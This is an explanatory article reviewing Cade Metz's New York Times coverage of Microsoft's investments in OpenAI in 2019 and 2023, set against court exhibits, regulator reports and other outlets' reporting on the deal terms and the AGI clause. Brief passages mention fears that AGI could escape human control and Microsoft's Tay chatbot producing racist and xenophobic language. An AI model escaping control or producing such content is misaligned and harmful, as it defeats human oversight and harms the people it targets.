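# Cade Metz's reporting on the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership, 2019 to 2024

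## Who is Cade Metz, and what had Microsoft and OpenAI agreed?

Cade Metz is a technology correspondent for The New York Times who covers artificial intelligence, driverless cars, robotics and virtual reality. He studied English at Duke University, worked summers as a programming intern at IBM, and later became US editor of The Register, a British technology news site, according to the Computer History Museum's *Cade Metz*. The Times hired him from Wired, where he had been a senior staff writer for six years. In the announcement, included in Talking Biz News' *NY Times hires Metz to cover emerging tech*, the paper's business editor wrote that Metz "reads technical papers for fun — and understands them". His first book, *Genius Makers* (2021), explains AI to general readers through the people who built it, according to Duke's English department.

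Metz reported on the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later made ChatGPT, at three points:

- In July 2019, writing alone, he covered Microsoft's first investment of $1 billion.
- In January 2023, with Karen Weise, he covered a further investment of $10 billion.
- In October 2024, with Mike Isaac and Erin Griffith, he covered the strains between the two companies.

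The companies kept their contracts private throughout, and most of what outsiders now know about the terms came out after the last of these articles. Readers can therefore check the reporting against information that Metz and his colleagues did not have.

### Where the terms come from

The richest documents come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, alleged that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, and his side filed internal emails, slide decks, memos and depositions as exhibits. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents and warned that the latest batch was a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The papers are good evidence for sums and dates because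 they are the companies' own, but weaker evidence of motive, since Musk's lawyers had an incentive to pick emails in which executives talk about money.

Two regulators also saw private documents. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, described the contracts in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), but blanked out many figures and some whole terms at the companies' request. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three partnerships of this kind and anonymised much of what they quoted. A good deal of what is known about the contract's terms on artificial general intelligence (AGI) still comes from reporters' unnamed sources and from documents that reporters saw but did not publish.

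### Why a laboratory needs a cloud company

Building a large AI model takes compute, the computing power of many specialised chips. The CMA explains that ordinary processors cannot handle models this large or the amount of data they learn from. Developers instead use AI accelerator chips, networked in data centres so that they can share one large calculation. Developers need these chips to train the model and also to run it each time a customer asks it a question.

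The chips also require spending on buildings, cooling, fast connections and a lot of electricity. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites press reports of developers waiting months for access to suitable servers. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected that to rise towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One cloud company told the FTC staff that the quality of results now depended mostly on how much computing power a developer could use in training.

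Much of the attraction for a cloud company is that, in the deals FTC staff examined, the AI developer has to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff call this "circular spending", and it limits the investor's risk. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner could not pay, it could resell the computing time or use the machines itself. The investor may also receive a share of the developer's profits and revenue, see the developer's unpublished technology, and keep rival clouds from having the same access.

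The exhibits show Microsoft weighing these gains well before it invested. In 2016 OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud. Amazon gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to a Microsoft slide deck that GeekWire found among the filings. Altman got Microsoft to donate $50 million of computing over three years and moved the laboratory to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The slides listed a "halo effect" for Azure among the benefits. A year later OpenAI asked for 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2, and Microsoft turned it down. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, liked the publicity but told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that he would not "take a complete bath" to get it.

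In July 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote to colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure revenue than from any return on its investment. At the trial, Michael Wetter, who works on corporate deals at Microsoft, said the company had collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship, Quartz reported.

### The money, and the ceiling on it

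Microsoft invested in three main rounds, each under a new or rewritten contract.

| Date | Microsoft's money | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option on a second billion | Microsoft becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and alone may commercialise the partnership's new technology. It may appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | OpenAI may also commercialise the technology, on conditions that the CMA blanked out. |
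| January 2023 | $10 billion | The agreement runs for about eight years, to 2030. Microsoft no longer has the right to appoint a director. |

The 2019 and 2021 amounts come from GeekWire's account of the filings, and the terms come mostly from the CMA, which gives the total as $13 billion. Microsoft did not disclose the 2021 round until January 2023, so for almost two years outside tallies of its investment would have been too low by as much as $2 billion. Microsoft invested more in October 2024, the month of Metz's third report. The CMA redacted that amount too, but the FTC staff cite press reports of $750 million.

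Microsoft's money did not buy ordinary shares. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". In March 2019 it created a capped-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a return up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in. Anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit, which also kept control of strategy and daily management through a managing company it wholly owned.

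Hood wrote in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion, roughly seven times the stake. Under a footnote, that figure would rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to GeekWire's report of Nadella's testimony in May 2026. Four such increases would take it to about $191 billion. Nadella confirmed the memo's figures on the stand and said that the return could just as easily have been zero.

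### What Microsoft could use, and what it could block

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute. OpenAI had to run its research, its products and the service it sells to other software makers on Azure, and it had to buy a series of supercomputers that Microsoft agreed to build. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, except for the rights OpenAI kept for itself and some material the contract excluded, including anything relating to AGI. Each company paid the other a share of what it earned from the technology, but the CMA does not give the percentages.

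Microsoft also had a vote on major changes at OpenAI. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, one of the exhibits that GeekWire describes, lists "Major Decisions" that needed approval from the limited partners, who invested in the subsidiary but did not run it. These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval took a majority, with votes weighted by the amount each partner had invested. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the total, which implies that the other limited partners together had put in less than $180 million and could not approve anything without Microsoft.

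Microsoft could use this power to block a restructuring, but not to choose OpenAI's chief executive or tell its researchers what to build. It never used its right to appoint a director, and it held a non-voting observer's seat on the nonprofit's board only from December 2023 to July 2024. Wetter testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights", but also that its approval rights covered the conversion of OpenAI's for-profit arm into a new kind of company. Both can be true because an investor without a board vote can still hold a veto under the partnership contract.

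The CMA similarly found that Microsoft's investment, compute and licence together gave it "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy, but not control. It described the investors' voting rights under the 2023 agreement as typical financial protections. That sounds milder than a veto, but a right to block a merger is a common protection, and it is a strong one when a dominant investor holds it. Microsoft accepted during the inquiry that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, though OpenAI at first told the regulator that Microsoft could not.

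### The AGI clause

Metz's articles describe AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles first published in April 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter's definition is narrower, since a system could meet it while failing at many things people do without pay. It is also more demanding, because the system must outperform people at the work rather than just match them. Neither definition includes a way to measure whether a system meets it.

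That gap mattered because a contract worth billions depended on the word. Under the contract, OpenAI's board alone could declare that the laboratory had achieved AGI. Microsoft could veto a merger, but not this declaration. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the purpose was to keep a technology that might change the world out of the hands of a single profit-driven company. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the first public sign of the arrangement to the 2019 deal announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

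Accounts differ on what Microsoft would then have lost. Willison writes that its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void, and The Decoder that OpenAI could have cut off its access. GeekWire limits the loss to future models, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* likewise describes a limit on future technology. The narrower version is more likely, because it fits both the phrase "pre-AGI technologies" and the CMA's description of a contract that excluded AGI from the licence but left the rest in place. On that reading, Microsoft would have kept the models it already had but not received later ones.

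The 2023 contract added a second trigger, "sufficient AGI", based on potential profit rather than technical capability. The details come from The Information, a technology news site. According to The Decoder's summary, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits to which the investors were entitled. For Microsoft, that maximum was $92 billion at the time. The board could make this determination before OpenAI had earned the money, but it could not act alone on this trigger because Microsoft had to approve its method.

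Two figures for the threshold have circulated, about $100 billion and $92 billion. The Information reported the first in December 2024, and Willison quotes a summary of that report. The $100 billion was the total owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, and the $92 billion was Microsoft's share. The Information also presented the profit test as the contract's only definition of AGI, but according to the later report, it existed alongside the board's original power to declare AGI. The later report is more detailed, and it explains why the companies kept arguing about that power after 2023, since they would have had less reason to if the profit test had replaced it.

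The evidence for this trigger is uneven. Smith's memo, released in court, supports the $92 billion figure, and the memo's 20% annual increase would explain The Decoder's remark that the figure had since risen. But according to GeekWire, the memo is a projection of Microsoft's return. The Information's reporting is the source for the link between that sum and a declaration of AGI, and for Microsoft's say over the method.

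The clause was more dangerous for Microsoft because the contract also barred it from developing AGI of its own until 2030, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by The Wall Street Journal. A Microsoft executive has since discussed the restrictions on the record. In November 2025, after a new agreement had lifted the ban, Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, reported that the old contract had ruled out AGI research and had also limited the size of Microsoft's models by capping the computing power it could use to train one. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told them: "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation." Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described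 the same ban on pursuing AGI. Microsoft could still build smaller models, and it built several.

Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. Under the reported terms, if OpenAI's board had declared AGI before 2030, Microsoft would have been left with the older models and, unless the ban lapsed at the same moment, no right to build a successor.

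## What did Metz report about the first $1 billion in 2019?

Metz's article appeared in The New York Times in July 2019 as *With $1 Billion From Microsoft, an A.I. Lab Wants to Mimic the Brain*. The Irish Times also published it under licence, as *How $1bn from Microsoft could help to mimic the brain*. It opens in a restaurant, where Altman holds up his phone to show the sum, "$1,000,000,000", in a contract he has spent 30 days negotiating.

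The companies had signed that contract early in the month and announced it on Monday 22 July. Metz interviewed Altman, then spoke to Altman and Nadella together by phone, and most of the article's business detail comes from them. They spoke on the record and knew the terms, but they also wanted the deal to look good.

Metz called AGI "an outrageously lofty goal". He thought the idea still sounded somewhat like science fiction, and he was struck that the two companies treated it in their agreement as matter-of-factly as a cloud service or a robotic arm. Nadella compared AGI to Microsoft's attempt to build a quantum computer and said a company needs such "high-ambition North Stars", a line that Metz used again in 2023.

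In its own announcement, OpenAI (2019) described a more capable system than Metz did. The system would master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person, like a tool combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A machine as capable as an ordinary person at everything would fit Metz's wording but fall well short of OpenAI's description.

### Dota 2 and the case for more computing

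Metz used Dota 2, a video game in which teams of players fight across a complex three-dimensional world, to show what the money was for. OpenAI had recently built a system that could beat the world's best players. It used reinforcement learning, which Metz explained as learning by extreme trial and error. The software plays, gets a score, and adjusts itself so that the moves that worked become more likely.

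Metz reported that OpenAI's system learned the game through more than 45,000 years of play, packed into several months. *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I.* (Kahn, 2020), an article in Fortune, gave the training time as ten months, which works out to about 54,000 times normal speed. OpenAI ran the game on tens of thousands of rented chips at once, at a cost of millions of dollars.

Metz named Google and Amazon among the companies that rented OpenAI the chips. He did not name Microsoft, because OpenAI had taken the job to Google after Microsoft turned it down, according to GeekWire. The article's main example of what Microsoft's billion might achieve was a project that Microsoft had declined to support two years earlier, though neither Altman nor Nadella seems to have told Metz this.

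Altman and his colleagues believed they could build AGI in a similar way. They thought they could rebuild human intelligence if they gathered enough data to describe everything people deal with from day to day and had enough computing power to analyse it. But unlike a game, daily life has no score and can't be restarted repeatedly. Metz objected more briefly that Dota 2 was a far cry from the complexities of the real world.

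Metz gave much less space to another OpenAI project, a system designed to understand natural language, though this line of work later led to ChatGPT. He suggested that the system might be used in digital assistants, or in software that analyses documents for law firms and hospitals.

### Where the billion would go

Metz reported four things about the money:

- Most of it would buy computing power.
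- Microsoft would eventually become OpenAI's only source of that power.
- Microsoft might pay the billion out over a decade or more.
- The dollars would flow back into Microsoft's own business as OpenAI bought computing from it.

Metz wrote that the deal was also a way for both companies to promote themselves, since OpenAI had to attract scarce researchers and Microsoft was competing with Google and Amazon to sell cloud services.

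The first two points agree with what came out later, and Metz stated them more firmly than some competing reporters did. Two days after the announcement, Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, described Azure as OpenAI's "preferred" platform, where Metz had written "sole". Kahn also wrote that some of the cash "may return" to Microsoft, where Metz had written "most".

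The slow payment schedule was based on a statement by Nadella, who said only that Microsoft would not necessarily invest the whole $1 billion at once. Microsoft ended up moving faster, and by early 2023, less than four years later, it had promised $13 billion.

Metz's best business analysis was his observation that Microsoft was investing dollars that would come back to it. Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, made much the same point that month in an email Metz could not have seen.

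The sums have since grown larger than any in the article. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, about twice the $11.9 billion it had invested since 2019 out of a promised $13 billion. OpenAI brought Microsoft another $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, put that at about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, more than the company made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices.

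These figures support Metz's account, except that $24.1 billion in a year is too much to be only Microsoft's own money coming back to it, as he described. Even if OpenAI had spent in those twelve months every dollar Microsoft ever gave it, more than half of the revenue would have had to come from elsewhere, presumably from OpenAI's customers and other investors. Microsoft's investment now looks more like what it paid to gain a very large customer.

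The figures include the share of its revenue that OpenAI pays to Microsoft, so they are not all cloud rental. They are also revenue, not profit, and Microsoft has to pay to build and run the data centres. OpenAI still owed $6 billion at the end of June, a quarter of the year's total. Wetter's trial figure of $9.5 billion for the whole relationship is hard to reconcile with the annual report unless it covers an earlier period or a narrower set of payments.

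Metz's article did not consider that a customer that size is also a risk. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an outside estimate, based on Microsoft's filings, that OpenAI accounts for about 70% of the company's AI revenue. Microsoft did not publish that figure.

### Altman against Etzioni and Hinton

Metz leaned towards scepticism about AGI. He wrote that most experts believed it would not arrive for decades or even centuries, if it arrived at all, and that even Altman admitted OpenAI might never achieve it. Metz noted that Altman, like others in the industry, still often talked as if AGI were inevitable. Machines had become much better at recognising images, identifying spoken words and translating, but in Metz's view this did not mean that AGI was near, or even possible.

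Metz then quoted two sceptics. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said, "We are no closer to AGI than we have ever been." Geoffrey Hinton, a Google researcher who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, called AGI "too big a problem" and said he would rather work on something he could see how to solve. The article ended with Hinton wondering why anyone needed AGI.

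The three men disagreed less than the arrangement of their remarks suggests. Altman was talking about how much AGI would matter, Etzioni about whether anyone had made progress towards it, and Hinton about what was worth a researcher's time, so a person could fully accept both Altman's claim and Hinton's.

The article left out the sceptics' reasoning. They disagreed with OpenAI mainly over whether bigger neural networks, fed with more data, would be enough. Kahn set out their arguments six months later. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had founded an AI company, saw no evidence that larger networks would suddenly acquire common sense or conceptual thinking, and said OpenAI had not shown that its systems could build representations of the world. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked whether OpenAI had heard of the law of diminishing returns. Altman had told Nadella in a July 2019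 video that making models larger "keeps letting us solve seemingly impossible tasks".

Events since then have favoured Altman on this question. OpenAI kept enlarging its language models, and the later ones could write software, pass professional exams and work through problems in many fields, which its 2019 systems could not. However AGI is defined, it is now hard to argue that the field was getting no closer to it.

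Hinton publicly changed his mind in an interview with Metz in May 2023, after leaving Google. He said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had also come to regard the technology as dangerous. His answer to Altman was now closer to "too soon" than "too hard", and his 2019 question about why anyone needed AGI still applied.

Metz's account of expert opinion was fair for its time. In January 2020 Kahn likewise wrote that many computer scientists thought AGI was decades away at best. Metz's article said less about the dangers of AGI. Altman alluded to fears, held by Musk among others, that AGI could escape human control, and called dealing with this one of society's most important challenges. Metz did not ask what either company planned to do about it, although both had promised in their announcements to put safety first.

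### The missing nonprofit and the missing licence

Metz wrote that Altman had remade OpenAI, "founded as a nonprofit, into a for-profit company" so that it could raise money more aggressively. The nonprofit still controlled the new company and would own any AGI that OpenAI built, but a reader would naturally conclude from Metz's wording that it no longer existed. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in a business whose directors had a duty to its mission rather than to shareholders. This became clear in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft.

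A larger gap in the version that The Irish Times carried is that Metz did not mention Microsoft's rights to sell OpenAI's technology. He wrote only that the collaboration "could yield a wide array of technologies". Those rights were a large part of what Microsoft was buying, but they had a limit. In its announcement, OpenAI named Microsoft its preferred partner for commercialising "pre-AGI technologies", the first hint of the AGI clause.

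In the joint press release, Microsoft (2019) called itself the preferred partner for "new AI technologies" and did not mention AGI as a cut-off, so a reporter working from that document would not have known that the licence had a limit. Metz came close to spotting this limit when he noticed that the agreement discussed AGI in matter-of-fact language. He treated this as a curiosity about how technology companies talk, although in a contract it was a sign that something depended on the word.

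OpenAI gave details of the deal to another reporter, Kahn, who asked that week. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn by email that Microsoft had a significant but not a majority stake, and that it was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it. He also said that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. OpenAI said that its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, but would not disclose the cap for Microsoft.

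Even Kahn's fuller account understated Microsoft's position, because the companies had understated it themselves. "Preferred partner" suggests that OpenAI might also work with others, but Microsoft's rights were exclusive. The minority stake that Brockman described also came with a veto over major decisions. Reporters could not have learned about the exclusivity or the veto from the announcements.

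### What Microsoft's executives were saying in private

In Metz's article, Nadella talks about ambition and closely links the pursuit of AGI to Microsoft's core business of "building the world's computer". The emails that GeekWire found in the court filings describe the investment in less lofty terms.

In January 2018, eighteen months before the deal, Microsoft was close to losing interest in OpenAI. Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive, told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone at the company to sponsor a bigger arrangement. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning a supplier of interchangeable chips. Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Eric Horvitz, later Microsoft's chief scientist, had proposed a collaboration on extending human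 intellect but sensed little enthusiasm. He suspected that OpenAI had taken up Dota 2 partly because Musk wanted to show how AI could crush humans.

Scott's main worry about saying no was that OpenAI might move to Amazon and disparage Azure as it left. He was not sure that this risk alone justified the cost.

In June 2019, Scott gave Nadella and Bill Gates a better reason for the deal. He wrote in an email that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood, with a note saying it explained why he wanted to do the deal. The email first became public in the US antitrust case against Google. Metz's article described the rivalry with Google as a contest to sell cloud services, but Scott had a more basic fear that Microsoft could no longer build the technology itself.

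An outsider could work this out. In January 2020, Kahn called the investment "a subtle acknowledgment" that Microsoft's own AI work was falling short, although he had no access to the emails and both companies had refused him interviews. He also doubted that the deal was really about AGI, because Microsoft would not own it.

Nadella said in his deposition that Gates opposed the investment and wanted Microsoft to develop AI itself. He has since said in an interview that Gates warned him he was going to "burn this billion dollars" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*). Hood's dismissive remark about the profit cap dates from 14 July, apparently after the companies had signed, so it came too late to be an argument against the deal.

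Nadella testified that he and Scott ultimately made the decision to invest because they thought OpenAI's work on transformers, the neural network design behind modern language models, was more promising than other approaches. By his account, Microsoft invested because of the language system, which Metz covered in a few sentences, rather than because of Dota 2.

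## What did Metz report about the $10 billion deal in 2023?

By January 2023 Metz no longer had to explain why OpenAI mattered, because more than a million people had tried its chatbot, ChatGPT, within days of its release on 30 November 2022. That January, Metz and Karen Weise, who covers Microsoft and Amazon for The New York Times from Seattle, wrote two articles about the partnership.

On 12 January, Metz and Weise (2023) reported in *Microsoft Bets Big on the Creator of ChatGPT* that Microsoft was in talks to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. The companies announced a deal on 23 January, and Metz and Weise covered it the same day. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Spokane, Washington, carried that article under licence as *Microsoft adds $10 billion to investment in ChatGPT maker OpenAI*.

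### Where the $10 billion figure came from

Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" and called it the third phase of the partnership. It promised to build more supercomputers for OpenAI and to put OpenAI's models into its own consumer and business products. OpenAI (2023) described the investment in almost the same words. Neither company disclosed the sum or the size of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

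Metz and Weise wrote that the companies had not disclosed the terms, then attributed the $10 billion figure to one unnamed "person familiar with the matter". They did not indicate which side the person was on or whether the person had seen the contract. In their 12 January article, they also relied on one person for the figure, but warned that the deal was not final and the amount could change.

The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported the talks in October 2022, without a sum, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). Semafor, not The Times, was the first to report the $10 billion figure, on 9 January 2023, in *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023). It cited people familiar with the matter and described documents sent to prospective investors that set out the terms and a target of closing the deal by the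 end of 2022. The next morning, Mathews and Kahn (2023) cited their own sources for "up to $10 billion" in Fortune's *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*, but credited Semafor with the figure. Metz and Weise credited Semafor on 12 January, but the version of their later article printed in The Spokesman-Review does not.

Bloomberg published the same sum on the day of the announcement, in Bass (2023), *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI*. According to GeekWire, Bloomberg also relied on a single person. Semafor was more careful. Capelouto (2023), in *Microsoft announces new multi-billion dollar investment in ChatGPT creator OpenAI*, wrote only that the companies had not specified the size of the investment and that Semafor had earlier reported talks about $10 billion.

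Four newsrooms reporting the same number supports the figure, but the reports may not have been independent, because unnamed sources can overlap and anyone who had received the investor documents could have passed the number on. Microsoft confirmed it only indirectly, 21 months later, when it disclosed "total funding commitments of $13 billion" to OpenAI in a regulatory filing at the end of October 2024. GeekWire reported this as the first official statement of the investment's size. Subtracting the $3 billion from earlier rounds leaves $10 billion for 2023, so Metz and Weise's source was right.

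### What "invest" meant

Metz and Weise had written that Microsoft "will invest" $10 billion, while the filing used the word "commitments". Mathews and Kahn had already pointed out that outsiders didn't know whether the whole sum was cash or included the value of Microsoft's services. In November 2023, Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* that Microsoft was paying in instalments and that a significant part of the investment was cloud computing. By June 2026, Microsoft had still not paid everything it had promised.

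Metz and Weise covered the computing side of the deal better in their 12 January article than in their 23 January article, which followed the announcement. In the first, they wrote that the new deal "would mainly provide OpenAI with even larger amounts of computing power". In the second, they wrote only that the earlier $3 billion had gone on computing, and did not mention that OpenAI had to buy it from Microsoft. Metz's best point in 2019 had been that Microsoft's money would come back to it. That point mattered more now that the deal was ten times the size. Semafor made it, writing that the investment "isn't much of a gamble" because OpenAI would spend most of the money on Microsoft's cloud.

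Semafor also reported terms that Metz and Weise left out of the 23 January article. Under those terms, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and would then hold 49%, with other investors holding another 49% and the nonprofit 2%. Leaving these out was reasonable if the reporters could not confirm them. GeekWire noted at the time that nobody knew whether the terms had remained in the final deal, and the 49% is still hard to reconcile with later disclosures. In October 2025 Microsoft put its holding before OpenAI's latest funding rounds at 32.5%, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry, though a share of profits can differ from a share of equity.

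The Times reporters, Metz and Weise, did better than Semafor on the $29 billion valuation, which Semafor had tied to Microsoft's investment. Citing two people with knowledge of the discussions, they reported that it applied to a separate deal in which OpenAI's employees would sell up to about $300 million of their existing shares. Mathews and Kahn had made the same distinction.

### Why Microsoft could keep the terms private

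Listed American companies must tell investors about anything "material", meaning important enough to affect a decision about their shares. When GeekWire pressed Microsoft on why it would not disclose the sum, a spokesperson said the deal was not financially material to the business. GeekWire calculated that a $10 billion acquisition would have been the fourth-largest in Microsoft's history, counting the then-pending purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. It asked Microsoft to justify its position and asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, what the threshold was.

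Microsoft had a case for treating the deal as too small to disclose, since it was spreading the money over several years and its board had authorised $60 billion of share buybacks in 2021. But Brad Smith's $92 billion projection to the board shows that the company did not treat the deal as minor in private. Metz and Weise mentioned the secrecy in only half a sentence, and did not ask how a deal they called a "clear indication" of OpenAI's importance to Microsoft's future could also be too small to disclose.

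### The "quiet" $2 billion

Microsoft had also "quietly invested another $2 billion" since 2019, according to the 12 January article. Two people familiar with the investment had confirmed it, and Metz and Weise credited The Information and Fortune with reporting it earlier. As recently as 10 January, Mathews and Kahn had written that Microsoft's only previous investment was the original $1 billion.

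The March 2021 agreement in the court exhibits, for up to $2 billion, supports this. On 23 January 2023, Microsoft mentioned that round only in passing, referring to "previous investments in 2019 and 2021" without giving an amount. GeekWire wrote that day that the 2021 investment did not seem to have been reported before, and that PitchBook, a database of private investments, had no record of it. The Times had published the amount eleven days earlier, but not the year.

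Two details in the 23 January article are slightly inaccurate. Metz and Weise wrote that Microsoft had invested "more than $3 billion", but the exhibits and the later filing indicate $3 billion at most. They also wrote that the extra $2 billion came "over the next few years". The exhibits show one agreement for that amount, though Microsoft may have paid it out gradually. The reporters stated the $2 billion as fact, whereas on 12 January they had attributed it to two sources.

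### From the human brain to Copilot

Metz's 2019 article focused on a machine that would mimic the brain, but in 2023 he and Weise wrote mainly about what Microsoft could sell. GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, already offered Copilot, a tool that uses OpenAI's technology to write snippets of code. Microsoft had just opened several OpenAI services to more Azure customers and said ChatGPT was "coming soon". The 2019 article had not mentioned Microsoft's commercial rights, but on 12 January 2023 Metz and Weise explained that the earlier $3 billion meant Microsoft could quickly build products on OpenAI's technology.

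They presented those products as a way for Microsoft to compete with Google, Amazon and Apple, and wrote that the company had an advantage it had lacked for more than two decades. Eric Boyd, who ran Microsoft's AI platform team, told them that Nadella expected the company to be "pushing the envelope in A.I." in all its products. According to a summary by Martínez (2023) for Mexico's national university, the article also covered GPT-4, the more powerful model OpenAI was working on.

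The best original reporting in the 23 January article is about Google. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had declared a "code red" to speed up AI development. The company planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Metz and Weise had seen slides and cited two people with knowledge of the plans. Their sourcing here was stronger than for the $10 billion.

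They also reported that the investment came at a difficult time for Microsoft. The company had begun cutting 10,000 jobs the week before, at a cost of $1.2 billion including severance and ended leases, and analysts expected its slowest growth since 2016. Nadella said the cuts would let Microsoft concentrate on priorities such as AI, "the next major wave of computing".

Microsoft and OpenAI began negotiating the deal in the summer of 2022, while OpenAI was still building ChatGPT, according to GeekWire's account of the court papers. ChatGPT later made the investment look much safer. Metz and Weise did not claim that the chatbot caused the deal, but a reader could easily conclude that its success had led Microsoft to offer the $10 billion, which does not fit the dates. A reader might also conclude that the layoffs were helping to pay for it, which the dates do little to support. Metz and Weise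 could have mentioned that the press had known about the talks since October.

### AGI in four paragraphs

AGI first appears about two-thirds of the way through the 23 January article and takes up four short paragraphs. Metz and Weise reused Metz's definition from 2019 and Nadella's "North Stars" line, and included no new quotation about AGI.

Metz and Weise had to bring up AGI themselves, because neither company's announcement used the term. OpenAI described its mission as making sure that "advanced AI benefits all of humanity", instead of using its usual term, AGI. The companies were dropping the term in public just as their new contract gave it a second definition, based on profit. Metz and Weise could not have known about that clause.

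Metz had leaned towards the sceptics in 2019, but he and Weise now wrote that researchers did not necessarily know how to build artificial general intelligence, "but many believe that systems like ChatGPT are a path to this lofty goal". They did not name anyone who held or rejected this belief, or tell readers that it was a change from Metz's earlier account. The article spent two paragraphs on Microsoft's quarterly results, so it had room to discuss ChatGPT as new evidence in the old dispute about larger neural networks.

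### The risks they named

Metz and Weise ended the article with the technology's "long list of flaws". These systems often produced misinformation, hate speech and images biased against women and people of color. Microsoft, Google and Meta had held back many of them for fear of damaging their brands. The last example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline after it produced racist and xenophobic language. The article dates Tay to five years earlier, but Microsoft released it in March 2016, almost seven years earlier. Martínez's summary of the 12 January article has the same "five years", so the reporters probably carried the mistake over.

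All of these risks come from what a chatbot might write, and the article treats them largely as risks to a company's reputation. It puts misinformation under "toxic content", which makes ordinary mistakes easy to miss. A chatbot can give a polite, fluent and wrong answer to a harmless question, an obvious problem for a technology that Metz and Weise expected to remake search engines. GeekWire's report the same day mentioned ChatGPT's tendency to be "confidently wrong".

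Metz and Weise did not mention that people might lose control of more capable systems. Metz had touched on that fear in 2019, when AGI seemed much further off. A news story written on the day of a deal cannot cover everything, but the subject was not obscure. Two days later, *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) warned below its headline that the AI future could go "spectacularly wrong".

They also did not explain who governed OpenAI. They wrote that Altman had "remade OpenAI as a for-profit company", repeating the misleading account from 2019. This was harder to excuse than in 2019 because OpenAI stated in its announcement that day that the nonprofit governed the company. Mathews and Kahn had written two weeks earlier that the nonprofit's board still controlled OpenAI and its intellectual property, and had named seven directors.

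Outsiders did not yet know that that board was poorly informed. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman answered that the release was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about it.

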